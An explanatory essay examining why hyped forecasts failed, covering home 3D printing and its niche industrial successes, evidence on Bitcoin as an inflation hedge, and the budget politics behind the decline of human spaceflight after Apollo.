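Printing at home makes most sense for things that shops don't sell, such as a bracket for one oddly shaped shelf. The printer's owner then has to measure the space and learn to use design software. Downloading someone else's design avoids that work, but if a design suits thousands of people, a shop could often sell them the same thing already.

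Early desktop printers also needed a lot of attention. A print could warp or come loose from the plate hours into a job, and the owner had to start again. If one print in five failed, each good one would use 25% more plastic and machine time on average, not counting the owner's time.

Even a perfect print is usually a single piece of plastic, while most things people buy combine several materials. TechRadar's *Beyond broken Bitcoin*, a list of technologies it considered doomed, points out that someone who could print every part of a phone or a pair of trainers would still need a fairly skilled worker to assemble them. If a family printed 20 objects a year that would have cost $5 each in a shop, Pettis's $2,200 machine would take 22 years to pay for itself, even with free plastic. Hobbyists enjoy printing and don't need to recover the money, but there are far fewer hobbyists than homes.

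### Where printing won

3D printing works best when every item has to be different, as with products fitted to a person's ears or teeth. If a mould is used for only one item, the price of that item has to cover the whole mould, so even an expensive print can be cheaper.

Hearing-aid makers had tried 3D printing since the late 1980s, but it took three inventions to make it work. In 2001 two Danish students built a scanner for hearing-aid shells. In 2002 a German company launched a printable material that was safe to wear against the skin. In 2005 the manufacturer Phonak bought a new kind of printer that, after some trial and error, matched the colour and feel of traditional shells. Printing cut production from nine steps to three (scanning, modelling and printing). According to Freund and colleagues, the industry then switched in under 500 days, and nearly all hearing aids now involve printing.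 *3D Printing and Hearing Aids*, a briefing from the US International Trade Commission, reports that the American manufacturer Starkey prints 98% of its hearing aids.

3D printing changed how existing companies made hearing aids, but it did not open the market to the garage entrepreneurs The Economist had imagined. The average value of a hearing aid imported into the United States fell by about 25% after 2007, and use rose from about 26% of Americans over 70 with hearing loss in 2008 to 32% in 2013. But buyers typically still paid more than $2,300 for one aid, and six companies still controlled about 99% of the world market.

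In 2011, the printer maker EOS said that one machine could make up to 450 dental crowns a day, each for a different patient, while some craft producers would struggle to make more than a dozen. Makers of clear aligners, which straighten teeth, use printing less directly. Align Technology, which makes Invisalign, prints a model of the patient's teeth for each stage of treatment and shapes a plastic sheet over it. It makes hundreds of thousands of aligners a day this way. Each model is a mould that is used once, so printing made it possible to mould one-off products.

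Aircraft makers want lightness more than variety. They usually cut titanium parts from solid blocks, which can waste 90% of the metal. In EADS's trials, printed parts needed only a tenth of the raw material and were about 60% lighter than machined ones. Since each kilogram removed from an airliner saved around $3,000 of fuel a year, an airline could pay much more for a lighter bracket and still save money. Printed parts later went into regular production. General Electric prints a jet-engine fuel nozzle tip as a single piece, where it previously took about 20. Its Alabama factory had shipped 100,000 of the tips by 2021, which is a high volume for a jet-engine part but a low one for a mass-produced item such as a bottle cap.

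### Did trade fall?

Because the hearing-aid industry switched to 3D printing so quickly and completely, Freund and her co-authors could use it to test the prediction that printing would reduce trade. They compared exports of hearing aids with exports of other high-tech instruments before and after 2007, using data from 1995 to 2016, and controlled for whatever affected all of a country's exports in a given year. If manufacturers had moved their printers close to their customers, exports of hearing aids should have grown more slowly than exports of the other instruments. Instead they rose by 58% relative to them.

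The paper also used a second method. For each of 33 countries that had exported hearing aids throughout the period, it compared hearing-aid exports with a weighted mix of the country's other high-tech exports, chosen to match them before the switch. By 2016, actual exports were about 56% above the mix. But applying the method to other products, as if they had switched instead, gave a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, so this result is weaker evidence than the first. By the same method, imports rose by 77%, and that result was much less likely to be due to chance.

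*Is 3D printing a threat to global trade?* (Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2022), a later version of the study, uses differences in when producers adopted printing to estimate its effect. It estimates that exports rose by roughly 80% and finds no sign that production moved closer to customers. The likely explanation is that printing made hearing aids cheaper and better, so people bought more of them, and companies that already had the scanners, software and trained staff supplied them. The printers cost about $150,000 each, and a company needed considerable expertise to get the most from them. In the 2019 results, low-income countries lost exports of hearing aids but imported more, so they gained as customers rather than as local manufacturers.

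Hearing aids, however, are an easy product to keep trading. They weigh very little, and the printed part is the shell, so a clinic that printed its own shells would still have to import the electronics. In the same study, exports of 35 other product groups that manufacturers print or could soon print rose by only about 6%, though these groups include many goods that nobody prints. Exports of light goods such as spectacles grew the most, while imports of heavy printable goods, mainly machinery, fell. According to UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade*, the boost to trade could be short-lived if local producers or consumers get better access to printers.

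The study is good evidence that printing a product doesn't automatically reduce trade in it. It cannot rule out a decline in trade in heavy goods, and ING's forecast runs to 2040, so it could still come true. But for that to happen, printing would have to spread far beyond the products that suit it now and reduce trade, the opposite of its effect on trade in hearing aids.

### The companies after the boom

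3D Systems and Stratasys, the two best-known printer makers, grew until about 2014. Annual revenue at 3D Systems rose from about $230 million in 2011 to about $650 million in 2014, and revenue at Stratasys, which had bought MakerBot in 2013 for about $400 million in shares, reached $750 million. Growth then stopped, and by 2024 revenue had fallen to about $440 million at 3D Systems and about $570 million at Stratasys. 3D Systems discontinued its home printer at the end of 2015, and MakerBot merged with a competitor, Ultimaker, in 2022. Desktop Metal, which had promised to bring metal printing to mass production, filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

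Sales of industrial printers, those costing over $100,000, fell in 2025 for the fourth year in a row, according to *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026) by the market research firm CONTEXT. The firm also found that shipments of printers costing less than $2,500 grew by 26% in 2025. Chinese companies, led by Bambu Lab, made over 90% of these machines.

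The latest figures are better for both cheap and industrial printers. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) reports that shipments of cheap printers in the first quarter of 2026 were 39% higher than a year before, and that these printers accounted for 54% of spending on 3D printers. Industrial shipments rose by 18%, with strong demand from drone makers. Makers of mid-priced printers are struggling because cheap machines have taken many of their customers, and shipments of printers costing $2,500 to $20,000 fell by 22%.

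China exported 2.46 million 3D printers in the first four months of 2026, according to *China Exported 2.46 Million 3D Printers in Four Months*. At that pace, it would export about 7.4 million a year, enough for fewer than one in 250 of the world's roughly two billion households. Many of the printers don't go to homes, since CONTEXT attributes a growing part of the demand to "print farms", businesses that run large numbers of cheap printers to make goods for sale.

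### Was it only early?

Believers in the 2012 forecasts could argue that the technology was merely early. The machines have improved, people are buying millions of them, and The Economist set no date for its prediction that printers would make almost anything. This argument has some merit for consumer printers. A forecaster who dismissed them after 3D Systems left the market in 2015 would have missed most of their growth, much as the columnist who dismissed laptops in 1985 missed most of theirs.

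The best evidence for optimists about 3D printing in factories comes from smartphones. Chinese printer makers report very strong demand from companies that print titanium phone frames and hinges for folding phones, and popular phones sell in the millions. But printed titanium parts usually compete with machined ones, and machining is slow and wastes metal. Printing can beat machining at high volumes and still cost far more than moulding plastic, so success with titanium hinges is weak evidence that printing could compete in making plastic buckets.

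3D printing wasn't especially new during the boom, either. By 2011, engineers had used it for prototypes for more than a decade, and the hearing-aid makers' first attempts were over twenty years old. Printing will probably get cheaper with time, since costs often fall as an industry gains experience (a pattern known as Wright's law). But its use in mass production depends on how the cost of a print compares with that of a moulded copy, and moulding can get cheaper too.

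Some of that saving comes from 3D printing the moulds. UnionTech, a Chinese printer maker, reports strong demand from companies that make shoe moulds. If a printed mould halved the tooling cost in the illustrative case to $10,000, the break-even volume would fall from about 4,400 parts to 2,200, and moulding would become cheaper than printing for runs between those volumes.

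## Whether Bitcoin protects against inflation

3D printing fell short of its hype because of costs that anyone could have worked out in 2012. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, worked as its designer intended and attracted millions of buyers. Many of them wanted it as an inflation hedge, an asset whose value tends to rise with consumer prices and so preserves purchasing power. They believed it was one, but the software could not guarantee that. In February 2021, Tully (2021) reported in *Bitcoin is proving it’s not the hedge against inflation* that Bitcoin's fans often praised it as the best haven when prices rise fast.

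Some large investors took the idea seriously. Blau, Griffith and Whitby (2021), in *Inflation and Bitcoin*, mention the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones, who bought Bitcoin in May 2020 because he worried about the money central banks were creating during the pandemic. In February 2021 the software company MicroStrategy bought about 20,000 coins, calling Bitcoin a "dependable store of value".

### The fixed-supply argument

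A central bank can create as much money as it likes. If it creates money much faster than the economy produces goods, prices rise and money loses value. Bitcoin's software allows only 21 million coins. According to the argument VICE summarises, this means no central bank or overspending government can devalue it. VoxEU describes this as replacing trust in government with trust in technology.

A schedule in Bitcoin's software caps the number of coins. The computers that process transactions earn new coins for each block of transactions they add to the record, about once every ten minutes. The reward started at 50 coins and halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years. The total can therefore never exceed 210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 21 million. About 20 million coins existed by 2026, and the supply was growing by less than 1% a year.

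Bitcoin's supply cap has held so far, but it limits only the number of coins, and the price also depends on demand. The price of a coin is the total dollar value that people are willing to hold in Bitcoin, divided by the number of coins. With 20 million coins and $1 trillion of demand, the price is $50,000. If demand falls to $600 billion and the number of coins stays the same, the price falls to $30,000.

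For Bitcoin to keep up with inflation, demand for it has to grow at least as fast as consumer prices, and nothing in the software makes that happen. InflationData (2018) similarly observed that many people expected the limit on new coins to be enough protection, but that speculative demand also moved the price.

Inflation can even reduce demand for Bitcoin, because central banks usually respond to it by raising interest rates. Bitcoin pays no interest or dividends, so its owners give up more by holding it when rates are high. Benigno and Rosa (2023), in *The Bitcoin–Macro Disconnect*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, model it as an asset with no intrinsic value, worth only what buyers expect to sell it for later. A simplified version of their formula is

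price today = q × F / (1 + r),

where F is the expected future price if the market doesn't collapse, q is the chance that it doesn't, and r is the interest rate after inflation. If F is $55,000 and q is 95%, a coin is worth about $51,200 today when r is 2%, and about $49,800 when r is 5%. In the model, higher rates also make a collapse more likely. If q drops to 90%, the price drops to about $47,100. So if bad inflation news makes people expect higher rates, Bitcoin should fall just when a hedge should rise.

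### What a hedge has to do

In a 2010 paper on gold, the economists Dirk Baur and Brian Lucey distinguished hedges from safe havens. They defined a hedge as an asset that, on average, moves independently of another asset or in the opposite direction. A safe haven does so during a market crisis, but not necessarily at other times. Protection against inflation is a third property, which requires an asset to move in the same direction as consumer prices. If gold rises on a day when shares crash, that is evidence that it is a safe haven, but it is little help in judging whether gold keeps up with the cost of food and rent.

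The standard test for an inflation hedge is a regression, which fits a line to past data:

R = α + βπ + ε

Here R is the asset's return, π is inflation over the same period, α is the average return when inflation is zero, and ε is everything else that moves the price. If β is 1, each extra percentage point of inflation comes with an extra point of return, and the hedge is complete. A β between 0 and 1 means partial protection, and a β of 0 or less means none. An asset with a β of 0 can still beat inflation if α is high, but its gains are then unrelated to inflation and may stop at any time.

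Bitcoin's ε is very large. Suppose its annual return typically varies by 60 percentage points and inflation by 2. With a β of 1, a rise in inflation from 2% to 8% would add six points to the return, which would be hard to notice among swings ten times as large. The same noise makes β hard to measure. With fifteen years of annual data, the margin of error on β would be about ±15, far too wide to distinguish a perfect hedge from a useless one. Researchers therefore use monthly, weekly or even five-minute data, which provide more observations but less information about what happens to savings over several years.

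Many of these studies also measure surprises instead of inflation itself, since market prices should already reflect expected inflation. A surprise is the announced figure minus the analysts' forecast. On 12 May 2021, for example, the US government announced that prices had risen by 0.8% in April, when analysts had expected 0.2%. That was the largest surprise in the data for *Is bitcoin an inflation hedge?* (Rodriguez and Colombo, 2024). A hedge should rise on such news, by roughly the size of the surprise or more. Bitcoin fell by more than 10% that day, but mainly because Elon Musk announced in the evening that Tesla would stop accepting it as payment. To avoid such interference, some researchers look only at the half hour around each announcement.

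### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

American inflation stayed below 4% from Bitcoin's early days until 2021, so the claim had never been seriously tested in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then reported annual inflation of 7.0% in December 2021 and 9.1% in June 2022, the highest in about forty years. The table compares the bureau's consumer price index with approximate market prices at the end of each year.

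| | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | End of 2022 | Change over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer prices (2020 = 100) | 100 | 107.0 | 113.9 | +14% |
| Bitcoin | $29,000 | $46,300 | $16,500 | −43% |
| Gold, per ounce | $1,900 | $1,830 | $1,820 | −4% |

Bitcoin easily beat inflation in 2021 and then lost nearly two thirds of its value in 2022. Over the two years, its owners lost half their purchasing power. Gold also failed to keep up with inflation, but its owners lost only about 16% of their purchasing power.

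Bitcoin's timing within those years was worse than the year-end figures suggest. According to Forkast, it reached almost $69,000 in November 2021, halved by January, and stood at $38,693 after Russia invaded Ukraine, while gold held up. The Federal Reserve began a series of eight interest rate rises in March 2022, and in June, when inflation peaked, Bitcoin fell below $20,000. Events unrelated to inflation also hurt Bitcoin, most of all the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022.

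Bitcoin's supporters can reply that markets look ahead, and some investors probably did buy in anticipation of inflation. Bitcoin rose from about $7,200 at the end of 2019 to $29,000 a year later, before consumer prices had moved much. Even after the crash of 2022 it was worth more than twice its 2019 price, while consumer prices had risen by about 15%. To preserve purchasing power, however, an asset needed to rise by only about 15%, whereas Bitcoin rose more than ninefold and then lost three quarters of its value. People who bought in November 2021, when inflation was already in the news, lost the most.

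### What the studies found

Some of the best-known evidence in Bitcoin's favour predates this inflation. Choi and Shin (2021), in *Bitcoin*, analysed 539 weeks of data from July 2010 to December 2020 using a vector autoregression, which models each variable using past values of all the others. They measured expected inflation by the gap in yield between ordinary US government bonds and inflation-protected ones. Bitcoin rose after unexpected increases in this gap and in an index of online prices. But it fell by more than 7% within three months of a typical jump in the VIX, an index of expected stock market turbulence, while gold rose. They concluded that Bitcoin was an inflation hedge but not a safe haven.

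The gap between yields on ordinary and inflation-protected bonds is an imperfect measure of expected inflation. In a panic, investors sell inflation-protected bonds because ordinary bonds are easier to trade, and the gap shrinks even if inflation expectations haven't changed. The gap therefore partly reflects investors' appetite for risk, which also affects Bitcoin's price.

March 2020 was such a panic, and it may explain another favourable result. Blau and colleagues used daily data from 2019 and 2020 and found that changes in Bitcoin's price came before changes in expected inflation, but not the other way round. They took this as evidence that Bitcoin hedges against inflation. To check that the pandemic was not driving the result, they split the data at 24 March 2020, but this put the crash in one part and the recovery in the other. The other periods they list also all include March 2020.

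*Inflation and cryptocurrencies revisited* (Conlon, Corbet and McGee, 2021) separated short-term movements from long-term ones and found that the link between Bitcoin's price and expected inflation was concentrated in a brief period around the start of the pandemic, when both fell and then recovered. Outside that period, it found no clear evidence that Bitcoin protected investors when expected inflation was rising. This seems the better reading of the early data, since a shared crash and recovery can produce a strong correlation even if Bitcoin is not a hedge.

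Studies that include 2022 are less favourable to Bitcoin. Benigno and Rosa measured price changes in the half hour around economic announcements from 2017 to 2022. When core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy, rose about 0.1 percentage points more than expected (a typical surprise), Bitcoin fell by 0.66%, gold by 0.19% and American shares by 0.45%. A complete hedge would have risen by at least 0.1%. Bitcoin's fall is not statistically significant if the data stop at 2021, so the result depends heavily on one year. Bitcoin had no measurable reaction to nine other kinds of economic news, which Benigno and Rosa call a puzzle because interest rates should matter even for a purely speculative asset.

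Rodriguez and Colombo reached a more positive conclusion using monthly data from August 2010 to January 2023. They report in their abstract that Bitcoin's returns "increase significantly" after an inflation surprise, but in the text they describe most of the estimated responses as statistically non-significant. They also measured returns only on the days of inflation announcements, so their cumulative effect after ten months adds up only those days and excludes the gains and losses on all the other days a saver would hold Bitcoin.

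### Why the results differ

The results depend heavily on the period studied because Bitcoin's price grew so quickly in its early years, when hardly anyone traded it. When Rodriguez and Colombo left out the years before 2014, the positive effect became much smaller. Even neighbouring years with similar inflation can give opposite results. Morningstar's *Will cryptocurrency protect against inflation?* reports that Bitcoin gained 1,318% in 2017, when inflation was 2.1%, and lost almost three quarters of its value in 2018, when inflation was 2.4%. A study that ended in December 2017 would have found Bitcoin a far better hedge than one that ended a year later.

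Bitcoin's response to inflation surprises can even change sign depending on the inflation measure. Rodriguez and Colombo found that Bitcoin responded positively to surprises in the consumer price index but negatively to surprises in the core PCE index, which the Federal Reserve watches closely. The PCE figures come out later, when analysts have already learned most of the news from the consumer price index. Forecasts of core PCE inflation were exactly right 55% of the time, compared with about a third for consumer prices, so there were fewer surprises to use in estimating an effect.

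Results also differ between countries because of exchange rates. If a country's currency loses half its value against the dollar, the local price of anything priced in dollars doubles, including Bitcoin, American shares and dollar notes. Researchers who measure Bitcoin's returns in that currency may find that Bitcoin rises with local inflation, even though most of the protection comes from the dollar.

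### Savers in high-inflation countries

Defenders of Bitcoin often say that it matters most to people in countries with high inflation. Turkey had official inflation of 64% in 2022. The dollar rose about 41% against the lira that year, while Bitcoin lost about half its value in lira. A Turkish saver who held dollar notes all year lost about 14% of their purchasing power, and one who held Bitcoin lost about 70%. In 2023 inflation was similar, but Bitcoin roughly quadrupled in lira. Over the two years, Bitcoin's price in lira about doubled while consumer prices rose about 2.7-fold, so a saver who held it throughout still lost roughly a quarter of their purchasing power. Dollar notes did slightly better, because Bitcoin was worth a little less in dollars at the end of 2023 than at the end of 2021.

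Bitcoin may still be useful to someone whose government restricts access to dollars, or who has to take savings across a border, because it is hard to block or confiscate. But that does not ensure that its value keeps pace with prices.

### Money printing instead of consumer prices

Another defence is that Bitcoin protects against the creation of money, which affects consumer prices only later and unevenly. This fits the timing of events in the pandemic better than the original claim does. M2, a broad measure of the American money supply, grew by about 40% between February 2020 and the end of 2021. Bitcoin's price soared over the same period, then crashed in 2022, when M2 shrank slightly.

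Bitcoin's price, however, moved far more than the money supply. It rose more than fivefold while M2 grew by 40%, then lost nearly two thirds of its value in 2022 while M2 shrank by about 1%. Low interest rates and enthusiasm for risky assets could explain the same pattern, and they probably explain the size of the swings better. Even if Bitcoin did track the money supply, that would be less than the original promise, because savers pay consumer prices for food and rent.

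### Holding for longer

Defenders also argue that people should judge Bitcoin over many years, and in October 2026 the figures narrowly supported them. Daodu (2026), in *Bitcoin or Gold*, calculated that Bitcoin had gained 28% in five years, while US consumer prices had risen 19.8% since December 2021. Gold had gained 126%. In the most recent year, however, Bitcoin had lost 27% while consumer prices rose 3.7%.

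Bitcoin lost its five-year lead over inflation within six weeks. On 3 December it fell to $50,910 before recovering to about $52,100, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Price Crashes 12% To Two-Year Low*. That was about 17% below its price in late October 2021, so someone who had held it since then had lost roughly 30% in purchasing power. The fall followed a warning from American security agencies that recent AI discoveries could affect some encryption systems, though the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. The supply of coins had not changed since the day before, but demand had dropped.

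Gold rose 2.5% that day, to about $3,750 an ounce, according to The Straits Times' *Gold surges as Bitcoin selloff sparks investor flight to safety* (2026). This is better evidence about safe havens than about inflation, and gold had also had a poor year. In November it was about a third below its January record, and one bitcoin had risen from about 12 ounces of gold in March to 17, according to CoinDesk figures in UA.News' *Один біткоїн став коштувати як 17,13 унції золота*. After the fall in December, one bitcoin was worth about 14 ounces.

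Bitcoin's ten-year return is still very high. It cost less than $1,000 in early December 2016, so someone who bought then had more than fifty times their money even after the crash. But most of that gain came from a tiny market growing into one worth about $1 trillion. Another fiftyfold rise would require a market of about $50 trillion, close to half of the world's annual output. The past gain is therefore weak evidence of how well Bitcoin will protect someone who buys it now against inflation.

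Some supporters expect Bitcoin to become less volatile with age, arguing, as the German market report *Bitcoin und Gold* describes, that a young asset needs years to establish its role. That may happen, but Rodriguez and Colombo found that the hedging effect weakened as Bitcoin became more widely used. *From Gold to Bitcoin* (2026), a post on the advocate's blog inbitcoinwetrust, accepts that gold did better over five years but interprets this as a sign that a historic rise in Bitcoin will follow. It gives no date for that rise, so a crash would not disprove the prediction.

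### A property that came from the buyers

Anyone could read the code and count the coins to check that Bitcoin's supply was limited. The claim that it protected savings was harder to check, because it depended on how millions of people would behave during high inflation, which the United States did not have until twelve years after Bitcoin's launch. Until then, people who feared inflation bought Bitcoin, their buying pushed up the price, and others mistook the higher price for evidence that it offered protection.

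Wider adoption did not settle the question either. In 2024 American regulators approved funds that hold Bitcoin directly, which made it much easier to buy. The price reached a record $126,198 on 6 October 2025, but by December 2026 it had fallen by almost 59%. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, held 852,500 coins by then, and *Bitcoin und Gold* calculates that at $51,000 each they were worth $20.8 billion less than the company had paid.

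## Why human spaceflight shrank after Apollo

The Apollo programme depended on one buyer, the US government, which wanted to put people on the Moon before the Soviet Union could. It succeeded on 20 July 1969. The rockets continued to work, but nobody has stood on the Moon since December 1972. For more than fifty years after that, nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit, the region a few hundred kilometres up where space stations fly.

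### What planners expected in 1969

About two weeks after the first Moon landing, NASA showed a government committee its plan for reaching Mars. The crew would leave Earth on 12 November 1981 and arrive on 9 August 1982 (Logsdon 2014, *Lessons from the Past*).

NASA had some grounds for confidence. The first Moon landing came only twelve years after the first satellite, and at that pace astronauts could plausibly have reached Mars in another twelve. An internal NASA plan from June 1969 included a lunar base by 1976 and a space shuttle by 1977, according to Space Daily. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had also expected permanent bases on the Moon before 2000.

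In September 1969, the Space Task Group, a committee chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew, gave President Nixon its recommendations in *The Post-Apollo Space Program*. The group proposed landing people on Mars before the end of the century and judged that NASA could do so within 15 years. NASA would first build a space station for 6 to 12 people, then join several such modules into a base for 50 to 100. It would put another station in orbit around the Moon, then build a base on the surface, perhaps in the late 1970s. A reusable shuttle would fly to Earth orbit like an airliner, and a reusable nuclear-powered rocket would carry people and supplies on to the Moon.

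The committee gave Nixon several versions of this programme, each with its own budget. NASA was then receiving about $4 billion a year.

| Option | NASA's yearly budget | First people sent to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| I | $8–10 billion in 1980 | Mid-1980s |
| II | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | 1986 |
| III | $5.7 billion in 1976 | Decision put off |
| Lower bound | Falling to $2–3 billion | None, and no crewed flights at all once the Apollo hardware ran out |

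The dates depended on funding. People could go to Mars in 1986 if the government roughly doubled NASA's budget. NASA had just landed people on the Moon, which was fairly good evidence that it could build the machines it needed. The expectations became hype because there was much less evidence that anyone would pay for those machines.

### The budget had already turned

NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.8% in 1961 to a peak of 4.4% in 1966, according to the Wikipedia article *Budget of NASA*. After inflation, its budget grew almost thirteenfold between 1959 and 1965. The pace of human spaceflight in the 1960s depended on this growth, so expecting the same pace to continue to Mars meant assuming that the funding would continue.

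NASA's budget was already falling. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* puts it at $5.25 billion in 1965, $4.97 billion in 1967, $3.99 billion in 1969 and $3.75 billion in 1970. The 1970 budget was about 1.9% of federal spending and, after inflation, roughly 40% smaller than the 1965 budget. The number of people working on NASA's projects, including contractors, had fallen from 420,000 to about 190,000 by the time the committee proposed going to Mars.

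Some decline in NASA's budget was normal, because developing a rocket costs more than flying it. But the budget would recover only if the government approved another large project, and President Johnson had refused to approve any of NASA's post-Apollo proposals. Logsdon points out that Johnson, not Nixon, made the largest percentage cut in NASA's share of the federal budget, though he did it by putting off the decision about what would follow Apollo. Nixon made that decision in three parts.

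Nixon began by ending the space programme's special status. Apollo had formally held the highest national priority, but in a March 1970 statement Nixon said that space spending had to take its place "within a rigorous system of national priorities", which meant NASA would compete for money with housing, health and everything else.

Nixon also declined to set another goal like the Moon landing. NASA suspended production of the Saturn V, the rocket that had carried astronauts to the Moon, and cancelled two planned landings to save money for later projects. Some of the rockets it had already built ended up in museums. Nixon wanted to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 as well, partly because the near-disaster of Apollo 13 had made him wary of the risk. Both flew, but when Apollo 17 left the Moon in December 1972, he said that people might not walk there again that century. Nobody did, in large part because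 of his own decisions.

Nixon decided to build the Space Shuttle without deciding what it was for. The Space Task Group had warned that NASA could make large savings only by ending crewed flight, because a crewed programme needs factories, control centres and skilled teams however rarely it flies. By the mid-1970s NASA's budget had fallen to about $3 billion, close to the group's lower bound, but the agency was still preparing to fly people.

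### One buyer with one goal

President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in 1961 even though polls showed that most Americans opposed the expense. He thought that beating the Soviet Union justified it. Apollo 11's landing removed this reason. The committee that recommended going to Mars admitted that, for the short term, "the race with the Soviets has been won", and that public frustration over Soviet successes, which had helped Kennedy's proposal, had faded.

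Clay Thomas Whitehead, a member of Nixon's staff, said later that neither NASA nor anyone else had given the White House a compelling reason to push the space program. Nixon told NASA's head in January 1970 that there was support for cuts in the polls and among the people he talked to.

No other buyer could take over from the US government. Apollo cost about $25 billion in the dollars of the time and yielded rocks, scientific data and prestige. A company could not have recovered that money by selling prestige, and universities wanted the rocks but could not have paid for a single flight.

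The design of the 1969 plan made this problem worse. Much of the case for the shuttle was that it would supply the station, and the station module was to be a prototype for the ship to Mars. When Nixon rejected the Mars mission, the shuttle and station lost part of their justification too.

Nixon's lack of interest may explain part of the decline. He slept through the launch of Apollo 15, and a more enthusiastic president might well have flown the two cancelled missions. But going to Mars would have required several successive presidents and Congresses to approve much larger budgets, and Johnson, who had supported Apollo from the start, had already balked at the first instalments. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon and also settled for stations in low orbit. Logsdon leaves open whether Nixon made a serious mistake or read the public's wishes correctly. The second fits the later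 history better, since NASA's share of spending stayed low under presidents of both parties.

NASA's budget shrank after Apollo, but its ambitions did not. People who wanted to go to Mars kept revising the date, while lack of money remained the obstacle. In 1990 a review led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine suggested raising NASA's budget to about $30 billion by 2000, or almost $40 billion after inflation. The actual budget in 2000 was $13.6 billion. A second Augustine review in 2009 again concluded that meaningful exploration would need more money, up to an extra $3 billion a year.

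### The Shuttle's arithmetic

Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972. It would carry astronauts and satellites to low orbit, land on a runway and fly again. George Low, a senior NASA official, had argued that the Shuttle would keep Americans in space "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal". The lack of such a goal made the Shuttle easier to approve but left it with too few missions to fly.

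The Shuttle was supposed to make spaceflight cheap and routine. Rockets were discarded after every flight, a practice that would make airlines ruinously expensive. NASA's *Space Shuttle Summary Report* (1969) considered both partially and fully reusable designs. NASA built a partially reusable one. The winged orbiter and the two solid-fuel boosters flew again, but the large fuel tank was lost on every flight.

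Whether reuse saves money depends on how often the vehicle flies, much as the cost of a moulded part depends on how many parts share the mould. The cost per flight is

F / n + v,

where F is the yearly fixed cost, n is the number of flights a year and v is the extra cost of one more flight. F covers the launch pads, workshops and staff. The following figures are illustrative, with F at $3 billion and v at $0.1 billion.

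| Flights a year | Cost per flight | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.16 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 25 | $0.22 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 10 | $0.40 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 5 | $0.70 billion | $3.5 billion |

Each flight costs more than four times as much at five flights a year as at fifty. Better engineering can do little about this at low flight rates, because most of the cost is fixed. If NASA halved v, a flight would still cost $0.65 billion at five flights a year. Flying more often would lower the cost per flight but raise the annual total (last column). Getting flights at $0.16 billion each requires spending $8 billion a year, and an agency with $3.5 billion a year can afford only five flights, at $0.7 billion each.

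Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Catches a Starship* that the Shuttles returned safely from orbit 133 times in 30 years. That is an average of between four and five flights a year, far fewer than an airline makes. On two other flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 were destroyed, each with the loss of all seven people on board. NASA grounded the Shuttles for more than two years after each accident.

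The 1969 plan would have given the Shuttle plenty to do, because a base with 50 to 100 people needs food, equipment and replacement crews, and a lunar base needs even more. Nixon approved the Shuttle but not the bases. In October 1971, before Nixon's decision, Alexander Flax, the chairman of a panel of government science advisers, reported that most members doubted the programme could succeed without a national commitment like the one behind Apollo. He added that planning something so large and risky under a fixed budget ceiling "does not bode well for the future".

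Even with more customers, NASA could not have flown its Shuttle fleet anywhere near fifty times a year, because the heat-resistant tiles and main engines needed weeks of inspection and repair between flights. After the Challenger accident, the government stopped using the Shuttle to launch commercial satellites, so the program lost some of its few paying customers.

The Shuttle was meant to make journeys to the Moon and Mars affordable. But it and the space station that followed took up much of NASA's budget for decades, which is one reason NASA could not afford those journeys. Logsdon calls the two programs "mortgages" that left little money for exploration.

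### What kept growing

The Space Task Group's proposals for spaceflight without people turned out much better. It wanted satellites for communications, weather forecasting, worldwide navigation and surveys of crops and water, and all of these became ordinary. The US military built GPS for its own use, and billions of people now rely on it or similar systems through their phones.

The committee recommended sending robotic probes past several outer planets in the late 1970s, when the planets would be conveniently arranged. NASA launched the two Voyager probes in 1977, and between them they visited Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. Robots have since landed on Mars many times, but the planned human missions there never launched.

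The quality of the forecasting probably does not explain the difference, since the same committee made both sets of proposals in the same report. Communications satellites had customers who would pay for telephone calls and television, and navigation satellites had the armed forces. Planetary probes had only NASA and a few other space agencies, so a technology can survive with few buyers. But a probe needs no air, food or return journey, and NASA could pay for one out of an ordinary budget without a president declaring a national goal.

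People kept flying to low orbit. The International Space Station has been crewed continuously since 2000, usually by three to seven people. It resembles the smaller station in the 1969 plan, but it came more than twenty years later than planned.

### Cheaper rockets and a paying customer

Reuse finally became cheap with SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. In December 2015 SpaceX landed a Falcon 9's first stage, the large lower part that provides the initial push, and it now reuses these stages routinely. The smaller upper stage is still lost on every flight. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025, more than the Shuttle made in thirty years.

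Before the Falcon 9, putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $18,500 on average, according to figures that Charting the Rubicon's *SpaceX S1 Chart Pack* takes from the prospectus for SpaceX's 2026 stock market listing. The same source puts the cost at $2,700 for the Falcon 9, 85% less, and $1,400 for the larger Falcon Heavy. SpaceX's target for its next rocket, Starship, works out at about $185, but New Space Economy cautions that Musk's claims about Starship refer to SpaceX's own launch costs, which may be well below what a customer would pay.

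The Shuttle formula helps explain why reuse worked this time. With the same illustrative fixed cost of $3 billion, the fixed cost per flight would be about $18 million at 165 flights a year. Most of the remaining cost would then be the variable cost, v, and recovering a first stage reduces it. A company that flew five times a year would gain much less from landing its rockets.

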